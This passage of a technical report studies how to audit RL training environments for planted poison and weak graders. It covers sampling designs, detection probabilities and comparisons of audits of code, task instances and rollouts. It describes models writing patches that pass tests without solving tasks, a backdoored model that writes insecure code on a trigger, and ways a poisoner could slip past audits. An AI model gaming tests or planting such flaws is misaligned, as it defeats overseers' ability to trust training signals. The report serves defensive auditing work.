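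Suppose half of the 800,000 groups in the worked example have mixed results, with an average total weight of 7 per mixed group. The total weight is then 2.8 million, and a sample of 10,000 takes one rollout for every 280 units of weight. If each poisoned rollout is the only success in its group, it has a 2.65/280, or 0.95%, chance of being selected, which is six times its chance in a simple random sample.

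The table compares the different rules, assuming that the auditor recognises every poisoned rollout. The row for the last pass uses the firing rates given earlier:

| Which rollouts the auditor draws | Chance of including a poisoned one in 10,000 | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Any, at random | 18% | 148,000 |
| Only rewarded ones | 39% | 59,000 |
| Only those from the last pass | 55% | 37,000 |
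| In proportion to weight, if each poisoned rollout is the only success in its group | 70% | 25,000 |
| In proportion to weight, if each is one of four successes | 37% | 65,000 |

Sampling by weight also works when the poison withholds reward. If seven of eight rollouts pass and the verifier wrongly fails the eighth, the eighth has an advantage A of −2.65, so it is as likely to be sampled as a rollout that is the only one of eight to pass.

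Monetary-unit sampling rarely picks an invoice whose recorded amount is far too low, but this known weakness matters less when sampling rollouts by weight. A rollout with zero weight taught the model nothing at that step, even if it contained poison. The poison could still affect the model later, once the same task produces mixed results and its rollouts have weight.

An auditor needs to correct for the unequal chances of being sampled only when estimating how common the poison is, not when just detecting it. Mohl and colleagues made this correction for their flagged transcripts.

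## What have audits of the same material at two levels found?

Most of the audits described so far inspected one kind of unit, and each used different material. If an audit of task instances finds more flaws than an audit of rollouts, its tasks may simply have been worse. A few audits avoid this problem by examining the same benchmark or training set at two levels, though all of them concern accidental flaws. Attacks on tasks and reviews of recorded attempts seem to catch partly different flaws, and their headline percentages differ greatly, partly because they count different things.

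### Attacking tasks and reviewing patches

Rajan audited programming tasks through attacks and reviews. In the attacks, a model tried to write a patch that passed a task's tests without solving the problem. In the reviews, Rajan checked whether patches that other models had already written, and that had passed the tests, were correct. For both audits, Rajan ran the patched code on a set of inputs and compared the results with those of the reference solution.

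The number of tasks that could be exploited depended heavily on the attacking model. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 got a wrong patch past the tests on 11 (22.4%). With the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs (57.8% on average), and it succeeded at least once on 35. Both models had access to the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, which a policy in training would not have. Without the patch excerpt, Sonnet 5.5 averaged 32.0%. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 code repositories.

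Rajan did not review patches for those 49 tasks, but two other collections have results from both kinds of audit:

| Material | Tasks that fell to attack | Passing patches that reviewers judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym, a public set of training environments | 2 to 4 of 16 | 26 of 485 (5.4%) |
| DeepSWE 1.1, a benchmark | 9 of 112 (8.0%) | 12 of 1,344 (0.9%), on 8 tasks |

The R2E-Gym comparison is weak. Sonnet 4 got patches past the tests on four of the 16 tasks it attacked, but on two of them its stated strategy was the same as the real fix, and Rajan had not kept the full files needed to tell whether those patches were real fixes. With so few tasks, the true share could be under 2% or over 50%. The 485 patches each come from a different task, so at least 469 of those tasks were not attacked.

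These patches come from recordings that researchers used for supervised fine-tuning, not from a reinforcement learning run. The tests still acted as a reward, because only attempts that passed them went into the training data. The same is true of SWE-smith, a training set that Rajan reviewed but did not attack, where 60 of 873 patches (6.9%) were judged to be wrong fixes. A second model reviewed the same evidence without seeing the first model's verdicts. Both models judged the same 6.4% of patches wrong, and 10.5% were judged wrong by at least one. In a third set, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, 9 of 384 patches (2.3%) were judged wrong. Models made all of these judgements, without any human labels.

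### Nine tasks and eight tasks

The DeepSWE results are more informative. Sonnet 5.5 attacked each task once with only the information an agent normally gets, and once with the tests as well. In one task where an attack succeeded, the agent had to write code that encodes and decodes data. The patch kept part of the data in memory, so decoding worked only in the program that had done the encoding.

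Rajan then reviewed passing patches by five of the highest-scoring models on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Of the 1,344 patches, 542 behaved differently from the reference on something the instructions required. Two models screened those and agreed that 47 were wrong. A stricter review confirmed that 12 were wrong, found 20 harmless and left 15 undecided.

The eight tasks with confirmed wrong patches are probably not among the nine that Rajan attacked successfully. Rajan does not list the eight, but says that the review covered the 103 tasks "not already fixed or excluded", and Rajan had already proposed a fix for each of the nine. Epoch AI counts 113 tasks in DeepSWE, which also leaves 103 after removing the nine and the one task that Rajan did not attack.

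If so, at least 17 tasks accepted wrong work, and each audit found only about half of them. The attacks missed eight tasks that accepted wrong patches from models that had not been asked to cheat. The review skipped the other nine, so these results can't show how many of them it would have caught or how much the two audits' findings would overlap.

### How much of the gap comes from counting

On DeepSWE, the 8.0% is a share of tasks and the 0.9% is a share of patches, so the ninefold difference between them is misleading. The review found wrong patches on 8 of 103 tasks, or 7.8%.

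The audits also applied different standards of wrongness. Rajan's attack figures count any patch that behaves differently from the reference on at least one input. The review figures are stricter, because a model then decided whether the difference made the patch a wrong fix. The table separates these standards. The first two columns are shares of attacked tasks, and the last two are shares of passing patches:

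| Standard | SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 4 attacks | SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 5.5 attacks | SWE-smith patches | R2E-Gym patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference on some input | 22.4% | 57.8% | 60.7% | about 76% |
| Differs on an input that the task describes | 8.2% | 21.8% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| A reviewer judges it wrong | 16.3% (a person) | Not measured | 6.9% (a model) | 5.4% (a model) |

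By the middle standard, Sonnet 5.5's attacks and the two training sets give similar results. The methods are still not equivalent, because the tasks differ and a patch written as an attack is more likely to be wrong than one written to solve the problem. Even so, the gap between 57.8% and 6.9% does not show that only an eighth of weak tasks cause trouble in practice.

An audit's results depend just as much on its rules for confirming that a patch is wrong. Rajan notes that another system, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts, while Rajan's own review rejected 0.9%. TestJack examined different models and attempts, and Rajan calls the 0.9% a lower bound.

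### What a task permits and what a model does

Even with the counting sorted out, the two audits measure different things. An attack shows what a task's tests permit, within the limits of the attacker's skill. A rollout shows what one policy did on one occasion. The two are related roughly as follows:

share of passing patches that are wrong ≈ share of tasks that let wrong patches through × share of passing patches on those tasks that are wrong

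On DeepSWE, the review covered about 13 passing patches per task. If the eight tasks had 13 each, they had 104 in total, of which 12 (11.5%) were wrong. Multiplying 7.8% by 11.5% gives the observed 0.9%.

Rajan also wrote new tests for those eight tasks and ran them on every passing patch from all the models on the leaderboard. The new tests rejected 31 of 437 patches (7.1%), including 19 that nobody has reviewed. So even when a task's tests let wrong patches through, most of the patches that pass may still be right. At a rate of 7%, an auditor who checks 13 passing patches for such a task has a 61% chance of including a wrong one, and needs to check 42 for a 95% chance. The average task with weak tests would probably require more checks, because these eight are tasks on which a wrong patch did turn up.

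The leaderboard models were not training on these tasks, so no reward was making wrong patches more common. A review of rollouts from an untrained policy could therefore understate the damage, while an attack may find tricks that no policy would try. However, some tricks in the SWE-smith data look much like an attacker's. One patch skips the exact path that the test checks, and another detects the test's random seeds and returns answers from a table.

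There is some evidence that attacks predict what models do. Across 134 public sets of results for SWE-bench Verified, models' pass rate on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks that people had rated equally hard. Most of this gap arises because an attacker can hack a task only if it can write a passing patch for it, and such tasks are easier for other models too. Among equally passable tasks, random selections matched the gap 9% of the time. For tasks that were hacked in at least two of three runs, random selections did so only 1.4% of the time, which Rajan calls a real but modest effect. Gupta and Joshi cite a more encouraging result, in which an audit of 16 samples per task predicted where leaky tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of those false rewards.

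Attacks can also miss flaws that a different check of the same task would catch, such as the five loose graders that Rajan found by damaging the reference output. A more persistent agent, which had up to an hour per task and was told to try at least three approaches, still scored zero on all 61 scientific tasks it finished, including four of the five with loose graders. A failed attack is therefore not good evidence that a grader is strict.

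BenchJack's audit of the shared testing software in SWE-bench Verified produced a nine-line file that turned every result into a pass, so by that measure all of the benchmark's tasks are hackable. Rajan's 22% to 58% describes a separate fault, in the tests of individual tasks. Repairing the shared software would not strengthen those tests.

### Adding recorded runs to an audit of task files

Two other systems compare the levels more directly, because each uses the same language model to inspect the same tasks with and without evidence from recorded attempts. Both look mainly for tasks that are unclear or broken, or that penalize correct solutions.

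*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Auto Benchmark Audit. In its static mode, an agent reads a task's instructions, tests and settings without seeing any attempts at the task. This mode flagged 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for a major problem. In its trajectory mode, the agent also reads recorded attempts and their test results.

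Wang, Bianchi and colleagues audited eight benchmarks both from the files (static mode) and with recordings (trajectory mode). The average share of tasks with a major problem was 8.5 percentage points higher with recordings. (The paper writes "8.5% more", but its totals add up only as percentage points.) The two modes disagreed more than this difference suggests. On average, the static mode rated as major only 53% of the major problems that the trajectory mode reported, with a range of 29% to 63% across benchmarks. Changes in the environment over time and contamination during a run appeared only with recordings, while ambiguous task data and leaked tests were easier to see from the files.

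Wang, Bianchi and colleagues take the overlap as support for the static mode. It could equally be a reason not to rely on that mode, since an auditor who used only the files would have missed or underrated nearly half of the major problems in the other list. Some of the disagreement may be variation between two runs of a language model. Some of the reported problems are also not real. When people checked 56 major findings from the static mode, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%.

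A more independent check used 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had decided to fix. The trajectory mode identified 14 exactly and three partly. Of the four it missed, the most important for an auditor worried about rewards was in a task called fix-git, where leftover installation files let agents cheat.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, ran a similar comparison with a system called BenchGuard. It gives a language model the task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings, and asks for contradictions between them. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, they then added the program that an agent had written, along with its result and the grading log. On 50 tasks from BIXBench, a biology benchmark, they added only a short summary of what an agent had done. The table counts the known faults that each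 model identified exactly:

| Model | ScienceAgentBench, 12 faults: files only | With agent's program | BIXBench, 24 faults: files only | With summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| At least one of the five | 11 | 12 | 20 | 21 |

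The paper highlights Opus 4.6's improvement on ScienceAgentBench from 83.3% to 91.7%, which amounts to one more fault found. BenchGuard had found all 12 faults before the benchmark's creators confirmed them, so these percentages are little help in judging how many faults it never finds. The BIXBench faults are a fairer test because experts had identified them independently. The summaries helped two models on that benchmark, hurt two and made no difference to GPT-5.4. Tu and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on how much detail the recordings contain. The drop from 13 to 8 for Opus 4.6 suggests that a summary with too little detail can even distract an auditor.

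Using several models on the files alone helped more than adding summaries. On BIXBench, the five models together found 20 faults, while the best single model found 13. The whole audit cost less than $15.

### What carries over to a planted poison

The difference between permitted and observed failures also applies to poisoned data. An attack that earns a planted reward shows that the poison exists, but not whether it has affected the model. A poisoned rollout with a nonzero advantage shows that the poison has entered the training signal.

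These percentages do not carry over to deliberate poisoning. Reading the files catches 53% of the problems that recordings reveal, but that figure is an average over accidental mistakes. An attacker who knows that a developer reads only files can choose a poison that the files don't reveal, such as one that arrives in a live web page.

A poisoner could also evade both of Rajan's audits. For example, the verifier from the previous section gives extra reward for a subtle security hole. An attacking model that looks for ways to avoid the work would miss this reward, and BenchJack might too. A reviewer who compares a patch with the reference on the inputs the task describes would see matching results.

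That gap is wide in practice. In the SWE-smith data, 41% of the reviewed patches differed from the reference only on inputs that the task did not mention, and Rajan's review did not check whether those differences were harmful. Skipping that check is sensible for accidental flaws, since a different patch is often just another valid solution. But a patch with a planted security hole would most likely be among that 41%. The review did catch one security fault, a login service that no longer checked for an encrypted connection, because the behaviour differed on an input that the task described.

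Rajan treated patches that matched the reference solution as correct and did not probe them. That is reasonable when the reference comes from a trusted project. If a malicious supplier wrote it, a harmful patch could also escape review by matching a harmful reference.

After confirming that a patch was wrong, Rajan wrote a test that the reference passes and the wrong patch fails, then ran it on other patches for the same task. On DeepSWE, 12 confirmed cases led to 31 suspects this way. The technique should work on deliberate poisoning as well as on accidental errors. A developer who has found one poisoned rollout could use such a test to search the rest of the log, at least for tasks that share the same code. The developer would first need to check that the reference passes the test, because in an earlier experiment the correct solution failed 65 of 105 tests written by a language model.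 In that experiment, a model acting as judge declared seven of eight hackable tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

No published experiment appears to have planted poison in training environments and compared how well auditors find it in code, task instances and rollouts. The nearest studies each cover one level. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), 14 machine-learning practitioners reviewed four scripts that define a model, two of which contained a backdoor. They had 15 minutes without a warning and another five after the researchers told them what to look for. The paper treats the results as qualitative and claims no detection rate. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) trained a model to write insecure code when its prompt suggests that it is working with other AI agents. Auditors compared its behaviour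 on matched prompts with and without that suggestion. Asking them to identify the trigger separated the model from a clean one more clearly than asking whether it had a hidden policy. Comparing matched prompts resembles the twin test for task instances, but it examines a trained model rather than its training material.

The earlier measurements of deliberate tampering, for SpecGuard and the four safety models, do not allow a comparison between levels because they cover different attacks on different material. For a proper comparison, researchers would need to plant several kinds of poison in one set of environments, train a policy on them, and give separate teams the same budget to search the code, the instances and the rollouts. They would also need clean environments, to count false alarms, and attackers who know which level the auditors will inspect.

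## How many task instances should be drawn from each environment?

Before auditors can check a task instance, they have to get its environment running, learn how the tools work and find out what a correct answer looks like. Other instances in the same environment then take much less work to check, so auditors may want to draw many of them. In two-stage sampling, the auditor draws environments at random, then draws instances at random within each one. Survey statisticians would call each environment a cluster of instances. If the auditor checks every instance in the chosen environments, there is no second stage and the method is plain cluster sampling.

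The drawback of drawing more instances from one environment is that they tend to be alike, so the auditor usually learns less from each extra one than from an instance in a new environment. The right number per environment depends on the auditor's goal. A number that works well for estimating how often verifiers are faulty may work poorly for finding a poison.

### How much information a shared source costs

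The intraclass correlation, r, measures how alike the units in a cluster are. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

r = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

If every environment had the same proportion of faulty instances, r would be about 0. If each environment were either entirely faulty or entirely sound, r would be 1. When the auditor takes n units from each cluster, the variance of the resulting estimate is larger than that of a simple random sample of the same size by a factor of

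1 + (n − 1)r

This factor is the design effect. Dividing the sample size by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent units that would be equally informative. For example, drawing 20 instances from each of 50 environments with an r of 0.1 gives a design effect of 2.9, so the 1,000 instances have an effective sample size of about 345.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured r for two sets of tasks that closely resemble training material. The first, GSM-Symbolic, consists of school mathematics problems made from templates by changing details such as the numbers. Whether a small mathematics model solved a problem depended mostly on the template, and r was about 0.74. Across samples of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from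 10. With 10 templates, an ordinary 95% confidence interval, which ignores the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

For 10 problems per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so the ratio of the two standard deviations should be its square root, 2.8. The measured ratio was larger, about 3.5. Qiu attributes the gap to the limited supply of templates. The sample with one problem per template used 35% to 75% of the templates available at each difficulty level, which made it more precise than the formula predicts. An auditor who opens a large share of a developer's environments would see the same gain in precision.

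For SWE-bench tasks from the same code repository, r was about 0.037. Drawing 20 tasks from each of two repositories, instead of 40 at random, raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave about as much information as 26 random ones. Much of the remaining similarity between tasks from the same repository came from difficulty, since some repositories have harder tasks. Once Qiu allowed for that, the typical r fell to 0.012. It also varied between the AI systems that attempted the tasks, mostly from 0.007 to 0.073, so r depends on the system as well as the tasks.

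### Why poison may cluster differently

Qiu's figures are for pass rates, and there is no reason to expect poison to cluster in the same way. Even on a single benchmark, clustering can depend heavily on what is measured. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined the score gaps between neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects. The median design effect across nine pairs was 1.88, but for one pair it was 31.5, because the gap between those two models came mainly from particular subjects.

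For a yes-or-no property such as being poisoned, r can be worked out from the attacker's choices. Let p be the prevalence among all instances, and let c be the chance that a second instance from the same environment is poisoned, given that the first one is. Then

r = (c − p) / (1 − p)

When poison is rare, p is tiny and r is nearly c. In the worked example, each of the five poisoned environments has 4 poisoned instances out of 200. If one instance drawn from such an environment is poisoned, the chance that another random instance from it is also poisoned is 3/199, so r is about 0.015. If the attacker had poisoned half of the instances in each bad environment, r would be about 0.5. A constant flaw in shared code affects every instance, so r is 1 and a second instance from the same environment adds no information. With one poisoned instance per environment, r is slightly below zero.

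So an attacker's poison can have any r from about 0 to 1, whatever the pass rates are. The auditor can't measure r in advance, because that would require having already found the poison.

### The best number for estimating a rate

Suppose the auditor wants to know what share of task instances have faulty verifiers. Let c1 be the cost of opening an environment and c2 the cost of checking one instance. A budget of B then pays for B/(c1 + n × c2) environments with n instances each. The variance of the estimate is proportional to the design effect divided by the total number of instances. Substituting the number of environments and multiplying out leaves only two terms that change with n:

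c1(1 − r)/n + c2 × r × n

The first term falls as n grows, because the auditor opens fewer environments for each instance checked. The second rises, because more of the instances are near-duplicates. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

best n = √[(c1/c2) × (1 − r)/r]

If opening an environment costs ten times as much as checking an instance, the best number of instances per environment is about 2 when r is 0.74 and about 16 when r is 0.037. The formula is standard. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* uses it to decide how many patients each therapist should treat in a clinical trial. *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) applies it to household surveys in eight countries. For contraceptive use in Uganda, the cost ratio and r happened to be the same as in the second case here (10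 and 0.037), and the result was also 16.

Aliaga and Ren point out that cluster size does not appear in the formula. The best number of instances to draw is therefore the same for an environment with 50 instances as for one with 1,000. They also note that missing the best number by a moderate amount does little harm. The Ugandan survey interviewed 25 women per area when the best number was 16, which widened its margin of error by only 2%. The survey in Haiti interviewed 33 instead of 13, which widened its margin by 11%.

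### The same thousand checks, spread or bunched

An auditor looking for poison needs to find just one poisoned instance, and for that purpose precision is beside the point. Suppose the auditor in the worked example checks 20 instances in each of 50 environments, and that the check never misses. If one of the 50 is poisoned, 20 draws from its 200 instances have a 35% chance of including at least one of the 4 that carry the poison. Each poisoned environment has a 10% chance of being among the 50 in the first place, so each has about a 3.5% chance of being exposed. With five such environments, the detection probability is

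1 − (1 − 0.035)^5 = 16%

This treats the five environments as independent, but the exact calculation also gives 16%. As calculated earlier, 1,000 instances scattered over the whole pool have an 18% chance.

Both samples contain 0.2 poisoned instances on average, but the two-stage sample is less likely to contain any, because its poisoned instances are more often clustered in the same environment. When it does contain any, it contains 1.24 on average, compared with 1.10 for the scattered sample. A second poisoned instance from the same environment is of little use to an auditor who already has the first.

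The table shows other ways of dividing up 1,000 checks:

| Environments opened | Instances from each | Chance that at least one opened environment is poisoned | Chance of drawing a poisoned instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 100% | 18% |
| 100 | 10 | 67% | 17% |
| 50 | 20 | 41% | 16% |
| 20 | 50 | 19% | 13% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 200 | 5% | 5% |

The values in the fourth column cannot exceed those in the third. An auditor who opens 50 environments has at most a 41% chance of finding anything, even after checking all 10,000 of their instances with a perfect check. Only opening more environments can raise that limit.

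Bunching reduces the chance of detection only slightly as long as n is small, because a poisoned environment in the example has so few poisoned instances that 20 draws seldom catch two of them. The reduction is much larger with a constant flaw. If the check recognises the flaw, drawing two instances from each of the 500 environments is certain to expose it, while drawing 20 from each of 50 would expose it only 41% of the time.

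If the auditor is willing to assume how many instances an attacker would poison, calculating the two stages directly is as easy as dividing the sample by the design effect and using the ordinary detection formula, and it is more accurate. With an r of 0.015, the design effect for 20 instances per environment is 1.28, so the shortcut counts the 1,000 instances as about 780 and gives a detection probability of 14%. It is right to lower the probability, since clustering makes an empty result more likely, but here the shortcut lowers it too much. Kaur (2026) warns in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the shortcut is only a rough one, because the design effect describes variance and not the chance of seeing nothing.

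### The best number for finding a poison

The comparison so far leaves out the work of opening environments. A thousand scattered instances would come from about 430 environments. If opening one takes as much work as ten checks, the scattered sample takes as much work as about 5,300 checks, compared with 1,500 for 20 instances in each of 50 environments. That is a lot of extra work for a rise from 16% to 18%.

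For a fair comparison, the budget has to be the same. Let f be the share of instances that carry the poison within a bad environment. A sample of n instances from that environment includes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n, and opening the environment and checking n instances costs c1 + n × c2. As long as few environments are poisoned, the chance of success is nearly proportional to the number opened multiplied by this probability. The best n is therefore the one that gives the most chance per unit of cost, which means the one that maximises

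(1 − (1 − f)^n) / (c1 + n × c2)

There is no tidy solution, but it is easy to try different values of n. At a cost ratio of 10, the best number is about 28 if 2% of the instances in a bad environment are poisoned, as in the worked example, and 3 if half of them are. The table shows what 1,500 units buy in each case, allowing for the limited number of environments and instances:

| Instances from each environment | Environments opened | Detection probability, 4 of 200 poisoned | Detection probability, 100 of 200 poisoned |
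|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 3% | 52% |
| 3 | 115 | 7% | 68% |
| 10 | 75 | 13% | 56% |
| 20 | 50 | 16% | 41% |
| 28 | 39 | 17% | 33% |
| 100 | 13 | 12% | 12% |
| 200 | 7 | 7% | 7% |

Drawing 2 task instances per environment was best for estimating pass rates on templated problems, but it would do badly against the thinly spread poison. Most of the error comes from using the r of pass rates instead of the poison's own r. With the poison's r, the square-root formula gives 26 instances when r is 0.015 and 3 when r is 0.5, close to the best numbers for detection. However, an auditor can estimate the r of pass rates from old results but has to guess the r of a poison.

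Since f is unknown, it makes sense to choose a number that works fairly well in both cases. Drawing ten instances from each environment gives about four-fifths of the best possible chance of detecting either poison. An auditor who has already read the environments' shared code has less reason to worry about poison that affects half the instances, and could move towards 20 or 30.

The formula assumes that draws are independent, which is a fair approximation when 4 of 200 instances are poisoned. (The exact optimum is 31 draws, and anything between 20 and 50 comes within 5% of the best chance of detection per unit of effort.) The assumption fails when each bad environment has only one poisoned instance. The formula then recommends 60 draws, but the auditor should check all 200 instances. Checking n different instances gives an n/200 chance of finding the poisoned one, so each check adds as much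 as the last, and stopping early wastes part of the effort spent opening the environment.

The ratio between the cost of opening an environment and the cost of checking an instance matters as much as f. Rajan's first attacking model cost about three cents per instance in model fees. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour and an environment takes an hour to set up, opening it costs as much as some 3,500 of those checks. At that ratio, the auditor should check most of the instances in each environment opened, and checking all of them adds little to the total cost. When a person spends two hours on each instance, as engineers did in the repair of SWE-Bench Pro, a ratio of 10 would mean 20 hours of preparation per environment. The ratio is probably lower for simple environments, which favours opening more of them.

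A less sensitive check also changes the best number. If it has a 50% chance of catching each poisoned instance, independently of the others, f is effectively halved. In the worked example, this raises the best number from 28 to about 42 and cuts the detection probability of the 50-by-20 design from 16% to 9%. *A meta-analysis-guided sampling plan*, which covers 14 animal diseases in India and uses villages as the clusters, likewise allows for imperfect tests at both stages.

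### How disease surveys handle the two stages

Animal health authorities have to find rare infections that cluster in herds, so their plans are a useful comparison. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* calculates that testing 9 animals in each of 62 herds gives a 95% chance of detecting the virus if 5% of herds are infected and 30% of the animals in those herds carry it. Testing 9 animals per herd would detect the virus in 96% of infected herds.

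Such high confidence within each herd is not always the cheapest choice. If visiting a herd cost ten times as much as testing an animal, the best number by the formula above would be 5 animals per herd. Testing 5 animals would detect only 83% of infected herds, but visiting 71 herds would give the same 95% overall chance of detection at about 10% less cost. The plan's 9 animals per herd would be best only if a visit cost nearly 60 times as much as a test, which may be realistic for a farm.

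Planners can also overlook clustering when they state what a survey will detect. *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* describes a plan to test 3,000 deer for a brain disease, 30 from each of 100 first-stage units, and treats this as giving 95% confidence of detecting the disease at an overall prevalence of 0.1%. That is correct if infected animals are scattered evenly through the population. If they were concentrated in 1% of the units, with a tenth of the animals there infected, the overall prevalence would still be 0.1%, but the chance of detection would be about 62%. A developer who reports that an audit "would detect 0.1% poisoning" should therefore state how they assume the poison is spread.

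A check that only decides whether a service passes or fails a quality standard can need very few clusters. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* works out the cheapest sampling plan for this kind of check. When clusters are nearly alike, with an r of 0.01, that plan takes 13 samples from each of two clusters. A similar plan might tell a developer whether a supplier's graders are generally sound. But it would be almost useless for finding the poison in the worked example, because a sample of two environments out of 500 has only a 2% chance of including a poisoned one.

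### Suppliers as clusters, and environments of unequal size

Environments can belong to larger clusters, since one dishonest supplier might poison several of the environments it sells. Suppose that 25 suppliers each sold 20 of the 500 environments and that all five poisoned ones came from the same supplier. An auditor who reads two environments from every supplier, and recognises any poison, has a 45% chance of finding one, compared with 41% for 50 environments drawn at random. Reading ten environments from each of five suppliers takes the same effort but gives only a 20% chance, because the auditor will probably never look at the dishonest supplier. Spreading the sample over suppliers reduces that risk and takes little extra effort.

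The worked example also gives every environment 200 instances, whereas published pools range from a handful of tasks per environment to more than a thousand. *Optimal two-stage sampling for mean estimation in multilevel populations* (2021) compares three ways to deal with unequal clusters:

- Give larger clusters a proportionally larger chance of selection, and take the same number of units from each.
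- Give all clusters the same chance, and take the same percentage of units from each.
- Give all clusters the same chance, and take the same number of units from each.

The last method is the simplest, but it undersamples instances in large environments. If the auditor checks 10 instances per environment, an instance in an environment of 10 is 100 times as likely to be sampled as one in an environment of 1,000. The other two methods give every instance the same chance. Selecting environments in proportion to their size also keeps the work per environment constant, which is one reason the household surveys that Aliaga and Ren describe use it. It makes the auditor more likely to check environments whose shared code affects the most tasks, but a very small environment could go unchecked for a long time.

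If each environment has only one task, as is common in coding, there is no second stage of sampling. Tasks may still share a repository, template or author, and the tasks that share one then form a cluster.

### Rollouts from the same instance

Rollouts are clustered too, since many of them are attempts at the same task. In the worked example, the poison acts in 10% of the rollouts of the 20 affected instances. An auditor who can read 10,000 rollouts might take all 64 from each of 156 instances. The chance that these include an affected instance is about 3%. If they do, the 64 rollouts will almost certainly show the poison, but that doesn't help in the other 97% of audits. Reading one rollout from each of 10,000 instances raises the detection probability to 18%:

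| Rollouts from each instance | Instances | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 18% |
| 8 | 1,250 | 13% |
| 64 | 156 | 3% |

These figures assume that the poison acts independently in each rollout, that the instances come from the whole pool, and that the reader never misses the poison. The worst choice would be to read one environment's log from the beginning. Each environment has 12,800 rollouts, so all 10,000 rollouts read would come from that one environment, which has a 1% chance of being one of the five poisoned ones.

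The formula for effective sample size leads to a similar conclusion. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies this formula to repeated runs of the same task. The correlation r between rollouts of one instance, measured on whether the poison acted, is about 0.1, the same as the firing rate. With 64 rollouts per instance, the design effect is therefore 7.3, and 10,000 rollouts give about as much information as 1,400 independent ones.

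Evidence from ordinary test scores also supports using new tasks rather than repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of allocating a fixed number of model calls on a multiple-choice test. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the calls for new questions and, when those ran out, new wordings.

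Reading several rollouts of an instance can still make sense for a human reader, who first has to understand the task. If understanding the task takes as long as reading one rollout, the detection formula with a firing rate of 10% gives an optimum of 4 rollouts per instance. If it takes ten times as long, the optimum is 11. A scanner needs little preparation for each task, so one rollout per instance is usually best.

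The number of attempts can vary between task instances. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs a few attempts at every task, then uses the rest of the budget mainly on tasks where some attempts pass and others fail. This reduced the variance of the average score by 13% to 34%, depending on the budget, compared with running the same number of attempts at every task. The paper was estimating scores, but the method might also suit an audit, because a poison that acts in only some attempts can produce mixed results. It would miss a poisoned instance whose attempts all receive the same reward.

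Clustering also limits what an auditor can conclude from a clean sample of rollouts. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts with five responses to each, and counted four prompts as producing a harmful response. The result supports a conclusion about the prompts but not about the 1,640 responses, because responses to the same prompt tend to go wrong together. Similarly, 10,000 clean rollouts of 156 instances are evidence about only those 156. By the rule of three, up to 1.9% of all instances could still be poisoned, or about 1,900 in the worked example. If the 10,000 clean rollouts came from 10,000 different instances, the limit would be 0.3%, or 300 instances, even though a rollout of a poisoned instance has only a 10% chance of revealing the poison.

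## How can checks at all three levels be combined in one audit?

An auditor who opens an environment to check some of its task instances can also read its shared code and look up rollouts of the same instances in the training log. Each check may catch a poison that the others miss, so using all three makes the auditor more likely to recognise a poisoned environment. However, combining them doesn't help detect poison in environments the auditor never opens.

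### From one rollout to the whole pool

Start with one poisoned task instance. The poison acts in a rollout with probability q (the firing rate), and a reader then recognises it with probability s. The chance that k rollouts of the instance expose the poison is

a = 1 − (1 − qs)^k

If the firing rate is 10% and the reader recognises 70% of poisoned rollouts, a is 44% with eight rollouts and 99% with all 64. If the auditor also checks the instance directly, with sensitivity t, a becomes 1 − (1 − t)(1 − qs)^k.

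Next, suppose that a share f of the instances in a bad environment carry the poison and the auditor draws n of them. The chance of catching the environment through its instances is

h = 1 − (1 − fa)^n

A code reading that recognises a poisoned environment with probability c raises this to

H = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − h)

Finally, if D of the M environments are poisoned and the auditor opens m of them at random, the detection probability of the whole audit is about

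1 − (1 − (m/M)H)^D

The last step has the same form as an approximation in *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) for animal disease surveys that sample a large part of the population.

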